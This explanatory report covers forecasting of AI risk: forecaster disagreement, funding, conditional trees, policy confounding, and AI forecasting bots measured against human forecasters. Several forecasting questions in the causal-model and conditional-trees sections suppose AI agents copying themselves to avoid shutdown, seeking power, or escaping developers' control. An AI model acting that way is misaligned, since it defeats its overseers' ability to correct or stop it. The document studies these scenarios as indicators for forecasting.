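Even a forecast about the right event can leave a decision open. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack will black out a large city for a day before 2030. A foundation can afford to fund either better security at AI companies or new control equipment for power stations, but not both.

- Ana thinks that an attacker would have to steal a model from a leading company. She puts the chance of a theft at 25%, and the chance of a successful attack after a theft at 80%. Better security would halve the chance of theft. New equipment wouldn't help, because a model that good would get past it.
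- Ben thinks that anyone will soon be able to download a capable enough model, so theft doesn't matter. He sees a 50% chance that power stations will still have vulnerable equipment, and a 40% chance of a successful attack if they do. The equipment program would halve the first number.

| | Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Security at AI companies | 10% | 20% | 15% |
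| New equipment | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Ana should fund security and Ben should fund equipment. A director who trusts them equally can reduce the risk to 15% with either program. If she first finds out which of them is right, she can reduce it by another five percentage points, to 10%. A hundred more forecasters confirming the 20% would not help her reduce the risk.

A hospital in the same city may need only the number. Suppose a day without power would cost it $30 million, and generators costing $4 million would prevent the loss. At 20%, the expected loss is $6 million, so both Ana and Ben would tell the hospital to buy the generators. At 10%, the expected loss is $3 million, so both would tell it not to. The generators don't change the probability of an attack, and the cause of the blackout doesn't matter to the hospital. A probability alone is therefore enough when a decision can't affect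 the event and the damage doesn't depend on how the event happens. Many people who make decisions about AI, such as legislators and safety researchers, are trying to change what happens, so they are more often in the foundation's position.

A comment on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* goes further, arguing that if a bill would halve a risk, a decision-maker doesn't need to know that the risk is 27.45%, because she wants to halve it in any case. That is too strong if the bill costs something. Halving a risk of 20% prevents a hundred times as much expected damage as halving one of 0.2%, so she needs to know roughly how large the risk is as well as what would reduce it.

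A platform could also reveal the disagreement by asking Ana and Ben, for each program, how likely an attack is if that program goes ahead. Answers to such conditional questions convey part of a forecaster's model without the forecaster having to publish the rest, but someone first has to think of the right programs to ask about.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

People seem to act most on forecasts of when AI will transform the world, by choosing careers or deciding what to work on. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that they shouldn't pick a date at all. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. In the distribution Ord cites for Kokotajlo, the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is 2028, but the chance that it will have arrived by then is only 27%. The median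 is 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to after 2050. The chance of arrival is 28% in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later, so someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within five years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so writing one keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He had once thought it was too late to write another. He thinks the people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects like this, while governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

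One commenter agrees that the range should be wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on early dates, because fewer people are working on those cases and an early arrival would be more dangerous. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and Ord's book helps only if it arrives later. With Ord's 20%, the urgent project has to do four times as much good as the book when it succeeds, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. With 50%, the two only need to be equally good. Although the comparison is rough, because the two probabilities are for different milestones, it shows that the numbers still matter to someone who accepts that nobody knows the date.

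A distribution over dates also leaves out what the world will be like when AI arrives. Ord expects most of today's leaders, companies and technologies to still be in place in 2028. By 2035, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Anyone planning for 2035 has to take a view on such things, so they need some kind of model for each part of the range of dates.

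### Does forecasting deserve funding?

In 2026, the debate over whether forecasting is useful turned to whether it should be funded. On February 25, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools carried a notice that the funder was winding down its Forecasting Fund. A commenter in the debate that followed said the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argued that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting altogether. Its author estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. He wrote that other causes had gotten hens out of cages or saved about 200,000 lives from malaria, but he knew of hardly any forecast that had demonstrably improved a decision. He suspected that forecasting survived because effective altruists enjoy it as a game, and he thought that asking three smart people would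 be more useful than asking a crowd.

The Swift Centre corrected his claim that it had received millions for research and teaching, and said that most of its income came from organizations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. An economist answered the point about three smart people with results from forecasts of social-science experiments. In that data, averaging a crowd's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about another 60%, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Much of the benefit came from the first five forecasts. But these forecasters often knew the field, and another commenter doubted that technical questions on Metaculus get the same benefit.

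The fullest defense came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*. According to the comment, the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but most of the details are confidential. One public example is its 2022 tournament, whose participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. That forecast helped inspire Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better benchmarks. The chief executive concedes that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI benchmarks have been disappointing, that the impact has fallen far short of what the institute's founder hoped for, and that forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, which often don't exist.

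This evidence is difficult to weigh. The confidential cases may be important, but outsiders have to take them on trust, as they do with an unexplained probability. Any kind of research would also struggle to meet the critic's standard, since few think tanks could trace a better decision to a particular report. His case against the platforms is stronger. An earlier comment on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* called the visible results of Metaculus and INFER, another forecasting site, underwhelming for the money, both in the quality of their rationales and in their usefulness to decision-makers.

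A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave what may be the best argument for continuing to fund forecasting. The forecaster saw little point in paying for more precision, because no important institution they knew of would act differently on 65% than on 63%. But Founders Pledge had recently paid to set up a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone consulted about that grant saw good forecasts as a side effect. They valued the process, in which people have to agree on questions, break down their reasoning and find out where they disagree. If they are right, a platform that publishes only the final probability leaves out most of what funders paid for.

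### Who would pay for explanations?

Written explanations take time that forecasters usually don't have. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects on AI risk, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or just under an hour and a half on each. According to the essay *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, tournaments rule out spending ten hours or more on a question. If five forecasters each spent ten hours on each of 30 questions and earned $100 an hour, an invented but plausible rate, the total would be 1,500 hours, or $150,000. Doing the same for the 700 or so questions on AI safety that the research group Arb has collected would cost $3.5 million, less than a quarter of what the Forecasting Fund granted in 2025. The essay favors facts, reasons and models for a few of those questions over mediocre probabilities for all of them.

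More time doesn't guarantee an explanation that both sides accept. In the same project, skeptical superforecasters discussed AI risk at length with people who were worried about it, and raised their probability of a catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.12%. The FutureSearch essay favors the format of a contest that Alexander ran in 2019, in which pairs of people with opposite views wrote joint summaries of the evidence. By the essay's count, four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. The essay argues that the superforecasters would probably have moved closer to the other side if they had worked through explicit models such as Davidson's, but nobody has tested this.

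The people best placed to write explanations have little reason to publish them. On a prediction market, a trader who shares her reasoning gives away her advantage, and Metaculus's tournament scoring has a similar effect. Consultancies such as the Swift Centre explain their forecasts to the clients who paid for them, and those clients may prefer that competitors can't read the explanations. Public explanations therefore depend mostly on funding from philanthropists and governments. The closure of the Forecasting Fund makes that funding harder to get, although Coefficient Giving's other programs can still support such work.

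The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts with detailed explanations more than a hundred times cheaper, which would bring the $3.5 million down to under $35,000. FutureSearch found in 2024 that language models were bad at producing really good reasons but useful for building simple models, and they have improved a lot since. Someone would still have to check whether the explanations are sound.

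## Can a causal model tell us which questions to ask?

Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters in the previous section, agreed on the probability of a blackout but not on what would cause it, and a platform could discover that disagreement only by asking them about the right programs. A causal model is one source of such questions. Each arrow represents a claim that one thing affects another, and many of these claims lead to questions that someone can settle within a year or two. The answers then go back into the model and change its forecast of the distant outcome.

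### From a worry to questions and back

Suppose a foundation worries that AI agents will escape their developers' control. It first needs an outcome that people could recognize, such as AI agents killing at least 10,000 people by 2040 while acting against their developers' instructions. It then asks what would make this outcome more likely. Two plausible drivers are how willing AI agents are to resist control and how capable they are. The foundation turns each driver into a question with an early answer:

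- **A:** By the end of 2027, will an outside evaluator report that an AI agent copied itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown?
- **B:** By the end of 2027, will an AI system score above 90% on a certain new mathematics benchmark?

A forecaster gives A a 25% chance and B a 50% chance, and thinks that neither affects the other. She then estimates the risk of the disaster for each combination of answers:

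| A | B | Probability of this combination | Risk of the disaster | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12.5% | 26% | 3.25% |
| Yes | No | 12.5% | 24% | 3.00% |
| No | Yes | 37.5% | 6% | 2.25% |
| No | No | 37.5% | 4% | 1.50% |

The products add up to 10%, which is her overall forecast. If she had said 3% before filling in the table, she now knows that her beliefs are inconsistent. At the end of 2027 she can cross out three of the rows. If A has happened and B hasn't, her forecast becomes 24%.

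The number of rows doubles with every question, so ten questions need 1,024. A causal model can need fewer probabilities because it specifies which variables directly affect which others. If each of ten yes-no variables has at most two direct causes, 40 probabilities are enough. But every missing arrow assumes that one variable doesn't directly affect another. If the same breakthrough would make both A and B more likely, the table above gives too little probability to both happening.

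### How much is a question worth?

The answer to A would move the forecaster from 10% to 25% or 5%. The answer to B would move her only to 11% or 9%. She can't compare the two questions by the average change, because that is zero for both: 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% is 10%, where she started. A useful measure has to count movements in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a move from p to q it is

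D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of a question is the average of D over its possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. It equals the improvement she expects in her log score on the disaster from learning the answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat:

- A: 0.25 × 0.0923 + 0.75 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.036 nats
- B: 0.5 × 0.00054 + 0.5 × 0.00057 ≈ 0.0006 nats

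Question A is worth about 64 times as much as question B, even though B's answer is harder to guess. Learning whether the disaster will happen would be worth 0.325 nats to her, so A gives her 11% of that maximum and B gives her 0.2%. The institute reports these percentages because someone who starts at a 0.1% probability of disaster is already nearly certain and can't gain many nats from any question.

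The measure counts any change in belief, even one that wouldn't affect a decision. The hospital in the previous section should buy its generators if the risk of a blackout is above about 13%. Suppose its forecast is 10%, and the answer to some question could move that to 12% or 5%. The question would score eleven times as high as B in nats, but it would be worth nothing to the hospital, which wouldn't buy the generators in either case.

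### Growing the trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts mostly through personal recommendations. The experts were a worried group, with 13 of the 21 putting the risk above 10%.

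Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability the most. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, because people otherwise tend to propose dramatic events that almost certainly won't occur. The interviewee picked the best event, or a combination, and gave the probability of extinction if it happened, then repeated the process for two later dates. The interviewers began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but soon asked interviewees to suggest their own dates, because those years didn't suit people who expected rapid progress. The result was a conditional tree, a simple network in which each event changes the probability of the next and of the final outcome. There was a $1,000 prize for any interviewee whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

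The institute's staff wrote the resolution criteria, and an idea could change a lot in the process. One expert's warning sign was AI that makes plans and is aware of its strategic situation, as Joseph Carlsmith defines these traits. The finished question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated each of them in about a minute, and five people who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for the experts. The staff kept 11 questions and later brought back two that they had dropped. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, while 11 experts each answered a few. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. Some of the questions received these values, as a percentage of the maximum:

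| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't help | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, the vote, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, revenue from deep learning has doubled every two years | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
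| By 2030, experts think that a pathogen able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and feasible to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no AI system passes tests of both general ability and alignment | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters seem to learn most from questions about visible harm, and the experts from questions about whether anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. But the ranking is fragile, because most of the 3.55% in the second row comes from one superforecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question was worth 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

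Seven of the superforecasters also filled in a table like the foundation's, with all 16 combinations of four high-ranking questions. Their answers gave an average risk of 0.94%, rising to about 10% if all four events happened and falling to about 0.3% if none did. The average was higher than in the earlier survey mainly because two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think either the news of the intervening months or the exercise itself could be responsible. If it was the exercise, thinking through the scenarios changed these two people's estimates more than the average superforecaster expected most of the individual events to change theirs.

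### Did they beat ordinary questions?

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.10). The advantage doesn't depend on the one enthusiastic superforecaster, because without the question about people losing access to their money and votes, the remaining interview questions that resolve by 2030 would still score about seven times as high.

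The comparison also favors the interview questions because most of them had passed a filter based partly on the tastes of the same eight superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. To check the filter, the staff kept two questions drawn at random from the bottom half. These averaged 0.14% of the maximum, about the same as the 0.12% for the ten platform questions. But the question with the highest value was one that the filter had rejected and the staff had brought back.

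The study gives fairly good evidence that ranking many candidate questions and dropping the weak ones is worthwhile. It gives less evidence on whether hour-long interviews are the best source of candidates. A fairer test would put the roughly 265 platform questions in the institute's collection through the same one-minute filter and compare the questions that pass from each source. It should also include more experts. The experts in this study rated only two of the platform questions, and placed one of them, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, third out of 13.

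All these values are also the raters' predictions of how they will change their minds. Nobody will know until 2030 whether they change them as predicted, and even then the new beliefs could be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were inconsistent. For example, if someone gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, her overall forecast of extinction must be at least 2%, so it can't be 1%. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted forecasters for new ones. The researchers suggest trying the method on topics where the answers come sooner, and the institute has run an experiment with baseball games.

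The method takes a lot of work. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, and the researchers would now write only one or two questions per interview. Platforms could also pay for good questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes extending reciprocal scoring to judgments of how probative a question is. However, someone who was the only person to see why a question matters would then lose points for saying so.

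### Why did the disagreement survive?

A question can also be valuable because its answer would bring two opponents closer together. In April and May 2023, the institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for such questions. As the previous section mentioned, the skeptics barely changed their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, which had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

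One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would reduce their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a drop of about 5%.

There is an arithmetical reason why such questions are hard to find. Suppose Clara puts the risk at 20% and David at 1%, and both give some test result a 50% chance. Clara would move to 35% or 5%, and David to 1.8% or 0.2%. The gap between them becomes 33.2 or 4.8 points, and the average of those is 19, exactly what it was before. This happens whenever two people agree on how likely the result is, because each person's possible new forecasts have to average out to the old one. (If they could swap sides, the average gap would even grow.)

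Now suppose David gives the result only a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The average gap falls to 17 points if Clara is right about how likely the result is, and to 7 if David is. So we can expect a question to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides give it different probabilities. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. If the same was true here, eight weeks of searching could not have found many questions that would settle the disagreement by 2030.

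The 5% is for a single question, and several together might be worth more. At least half of the participants in each group found some question that was worth 5% to 10% of the maximum to them personally. But the two groups mostly valued different questions. The worried participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, and the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute's summary, adds that popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities didn't seem to be strong cruxes for either side.

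The groups differed much more about the pace of change over centuries. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. The worried group saw a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the skeptics saw 30%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A benchmark result in 2028 won't show which starting point is right.

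When two people reason from such different starting points, a list of questions may not show where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that each person fill in the other's breakdown of the problem with their own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than inventing one. If Clara uses David's variables and still gets 20%, they disagree about the probabilities. If she gets 2%, his breakdown probably leaves out whatever worries her.

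Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This makes sense, because people would assume that peers who changed their minds had learned something important. But persuading those peers to worry less would not by itself make AI safer.

### When a good policy looks dangerous

The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* page lists conditional policy forecasts, meant to identify the most promising policies, among the institute's work. Even if every forecaster is honest and perfectly informed, such forecasts can badly mislead a legislator, who would naturally read them as predictions of what a policy will do.

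Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI crisis in the next few years. The legislature has an 80% chance of regulating AI if there is a crisis and a 10% chance if there isn't. Without regulation, the chance of a disaster is 30% if there is a crisis and 2% if there isn't. Regulation halves both of these chances.

| Situation | Probability | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, regulation | 16% | 15% |
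| Crisis, no regulation | 4% | 30% |
| No crisis, regulation | 8% | 1% |
| No crisis, no regulation | 72% | 2% |

The correct conditional forecasts are

- disaster given regulation: (0.16 × 15% + 0.08 × 1%) / 0.24 ≈ 10%
- disaster given no regulation: (0.04 × 30% + 0.72 × 2%) / 0.76 ≈ 3.5%

Regulation halves the risk here, but a legislator who sees these two numbers will conclude that it triples the risk. If she could impose regulation whatever happened, the risk would be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.8%. If she could block it whatever happened, the risk would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. Regulation looks dangerous because two thirds of the cases with regulation are crises, compared with about one in twenty of the cases without.

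The measure of a question's worth has the same limitation, because it is computed from conditional probabilities. "Will the legislature regulate AI?" would be worth 3.8% of the maximum here, slightly more than the superforecasters' favorite question for 2030. The question is useful to someone who wants a warning sign, but a legislator voting on the law could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its value.

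The conditional trees contain at least one link of this kind. On average, the superforecasters would lower their estimate of extinction risk by about a fifth if no AI system passed tests of both ability and alignment by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that nobody would have built AGI. That answer is not a reason to hold back alignment research. The researchers note that they didn't limit the trees to causal links or ask the interviewees about causes, so the trees are lists of warning signs. A government would need a causal model to decide which of those signs it could usefully change.

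### From conditional to causal forecasts

One remedy is to ask about the common cause as well. Forecasters would give the probability of a crisis and the risk of disaster in each of the four situations in the table. Anyone could then weight the crisis figures by 20% and the others by 80% to get the correct risks, 3.8% with regulation and 7.6% without. This works only if somebody has thought of every important common cause. It also gives the wrong answer if the question writers hold too much fixed. If regulation works by making companies release fewer dangerous systems, forecasters who are told to assume a certain number of dangerous systems will see no benefit from it. Choosing what to hold fixed requires a causal model, because conditional forecasts can't settle that choice, however many are collected.

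Another remedy is to ask later, once everyone knows whether there is a crisis. A vote for regulation is then no longer evidence of a crisis, and the forecasts during a crisis become 15% with regulation and 30% without. The problem returns if legislators know something that forecasters don't, for example from a secret briefing. A forecast made just before the vote may also come too late to influence the law.

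The cleanest solution is to make some of the decisions at random. Suppose the legislature announces a 5% chance that it will decide on regulation by coin toss instead of by vote. The platform asks for the risk of disaster if the toss leads to regulation and if the toss leads to no regulation. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on whether there is a crisis, so the honest answers are 3.8% with regulation and 7.6% without. Each forecast has only a 2.5% chance of being scored, so the platform would have to offer 40 times the usual reward to make it as worthwhile as a forecast that is certain to be scored.

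Legislatures are unlikely to decide major AI laws at random, even occasionally, but smaller decisions are more promising candidates for randomization. A funder could draw lots between grant applications that it considers equally good, or an AI company could give a new monitoring tool to a random half of its teams. Forecasters could predict the effects beforehand, and their predictions could be compared with the results. Such experiments can show whether the tool catches more misbehavior, but estimating how that affects the risk of a catastrophe still requires a model.

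A platform can also ask forecasters what a law would do if the legislature passed it for reasons unconnected with any crisis, which is the question the legislator cares about. But if the law passes in the ordinary way, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the platform can't score the answers, and the legislator has to judge them by the reasons forecasters give.

### What Metaculus offers

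Metaculus has several features that come close to parts of a causal model. In a conditional pair, forecasters say how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. Once the condition resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't occur and eventually scores the other. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series based on the institute's study, includes the question on extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs that connect them, and runs until July 2100. The superforecasters in the study gave only a 6% chance to their highest-valued indicator, that AI kills over a million people. If they are right, forecasts of what would follow such an event will probably never be scored.

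A question group puts several related questions on one page, such as whether an event will happen by 2027, by 2030 and by 2035. An index combines the forecasts on several questions into one number, using weights. This makes it easy to follow a broad subject, but the weights are somebody's judgment, and a fixed weight can't show that one driver's effect depends on another. In the example above, regulation lowers the risk by 15 percentage points in a crisis and by one point otherwise, so no single weight for regulation is right in both cases.

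The Labor Hub gathers forecasts about AI's effects on work. These can be more useful to a modeler than a single headline number. Someone who believes that AI will replace office workers well before it replaces nurses can check whether the forecasts for the two kinds of work diverge, and an economist who expects new jobs to make up for the lost ones can compare those forecasts with the ones for total employment. The reader still has to supply the causal links between the questions.

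Key Factors is the Metaculus feature most like a list of causes. Users write down what they think will drive the answer to a question, and others vote on the suggestions. In October 2025, the factors with the most votes on the page for weakly general AI were jokes, probably because voting takes little effort and people vote for what amuses them as readily as for what would change their forecast.

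Metaculus could instead ask each voter for the probability of the factor and their forecast if the factor turns out to be true. The page could then rank factors by their value in nats, much as McCaslin and colleagues hoped platforms would rank questions. A joke that changed nobody's forecast would score zero, however many people liked it. But the ranking would depend on who voted. In the conditional trees study, the question of whether AI systems would be buying goods on their own by 2030 came last among the superforecasters' questions for that year and second among the experts'.

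## Do AI forecasters do better with explicit models?

Researchers can test whether a causal model helps an AI forecaster by running it on hundreds of questions, then changing one instruction so that it uses a causal model and running it again. Human tournaments can't do this fairly, because a person who answers the same question twice remembers her first answer.

### How such a system works

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a simple AI forecaster, or bot. Metaculus runs 65 versions of it with different language models. The bot first searches for news about the question. The language model then receives the question, its resolution criteria, a summary of the news and a prompt of about 30 lines. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model how much time is left and what the answer will be if nothing changes. Metaculus also asks for one scenario that leads to No and one that leads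 to Yes, and adds that the world usually changes slowly. The model answers five times, and the bot combines the five probabilities.

Many developers add a recalibration step, called Platt scaling. It turns the combined probability p into a corrected one, p′:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

Developers estimate a and b from earlier questions. Suppose the five answers are 62%, 70%, 75%, 78% and 90%, with a median of 75%. If a is −0.2 and b is 0.8, the bot submits 66%. A b below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, and a negative a lowers forecasts that tend to be too high. Language models' forecasts seem to have this upward bias. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared models on one set of questions where their average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but 29% of the events happened.

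The strongest systems do more research. According to the Hindustan Times, some use models from several companies to investigate different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, also buys data that ordinary chatbots can't easily access.

### Have they caught up with people?

FutureEval, Metaculus's benchmark for AI forecasters, consists of a leaderboard of standard models, tournaments for bots, and human baselines, as Metaculus (2026) explains. In five seasons so far, the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters have answered the same questions. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and scores the bots on each question by

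100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of it)

If the professionals give 80% to what happens, a bot team at 65.5% scores −20 and one at 79% scores −1.3. The averages are:

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
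| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals' lead in 2026 is small enough to be luck. The seasons aren't fully comparable because the 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus notes that professionals tend to lead by more on other types. But on yes-or-no questions, the bots' score rose from −14.8 in spring 2025 to −2.5 in 2026, so most of the change is probably real.

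Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. They may have gained less from combining their forecasts because they could see one another's.

According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, mixes questions from prediction markets with questions that a program generates from databases. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters did better, at 0.081, but extrapolating the trend gave parity in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity in July 2026, four months earlier than the trend had implied.

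Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, so the AI systems are catching up with human performance from that year. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, especially since people now use AI in their research. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is instead biased against AI, because it compares a single model with the median forecast of many people.

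Market questions raise another problem, because the forecasters see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, as of August 11, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price. A program that copied the price without any reasoning would therefore have been very hard to beat on these questions.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season. The Cup has about fifty questions, and luck matters a lot. Only two of the people in the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. Bots also have an advantage because they can forecast on every question as soon as it opens and update daily. The Cup, ForecastBench and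 FutureEval together suggest that the best bots and the best people are now about equally accurate on questions that resolve within months.

### Why not test on old questions?

Developers could get results much sooner by testing their systems on questions that have already resolved. Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman accuracy based on such tests, because the model may have learned the answer in training, or a search may return an article written after the event. Telling a model to forecast as if it had not learned the answer works badly.

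Even a small leak of answers can make a system appear to beat human forecasters. In one test on resolved questions, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, better than the median superforecaster's 0.111. A system only as good as the median superforecaster would also score 0.108 if it had the answers to 2.7% of the questions. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of their search results, and a single question can involve many results. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

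Another team reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its model and 0.0952 for a human crowd. The team had recalibrated the model's forecasts but not the crowd's, and without recalibration the model scored 0.0999. A later check on different questions didn't reproduce the result.

Tests on old questions are useful for developing a system if the developer strictly excludes later information. They are less useful for showing that the system beats people, so Metaculus relies on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

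### Which steps raise accuracy?

Metaculus concluded in a May 2026 synthesis of 11 of its analyses that the choice of language model mattered most in the first four tournaments. Simple bots with the newest models often finished in the top five. By late 2025 nearly all developers used such models, and the software around them began to matter more. The five best systems beat a simple bot with a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question. New models add about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly six to twelve months of progress.

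The best controlled evidence concerns how long a model reasons. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning. The version that reasoned more won all eight comparisons. This would happen by chance one time in 256 if the comparisons were independent, but they weren't quite, because all the bots answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. These results show that extra reasoning helps, but not whether the models used it to build anything like a causal model.

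Combining forecasts also helped when the groups were small. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the team of professionals, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger groups did worse because they included weaker bots.

For more specific habits of reasoning, the evidence comes from surveys of the developers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers in fall 2025, of whom 29 had won prizes. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* repeated the exercise in spring 2026, with about 41 bots in most comparisons. The numbers below are correlations with a bot's score:

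| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 among winners | +0.02 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 among winners | −0.03 |
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Researching subquestions | | +0.24 |
| Describing future scenarios | | −0.10 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners did this | −0.19 |

Using base rates appeared to help in the fall but not in the spring. But with only 41 bots, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to +0.3, so the surveys don't show that base rates are useless. They also can't separate the effect of a practice from the effect of the kind of developer who uses it. The negative survey result for combining forecasts is a good reason for caution, since the direct comparison of teams suggested the opposite.

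Metaculus tested 33 features in the spring survey. At the usual 5% level, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. Four did, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. One of the four was whether a bot checked similar questions or prediction markets, so some bots may have done well just by borrowing other people's forecasts.

Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others in two rounds of Metaculus's experiments. This is weak evidence against explicit models, because the samples were small and an instruction to update like a Bayesian doesn't give the language model a causal graph or make it do the arithmetic.

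### Direct tests of decomposition

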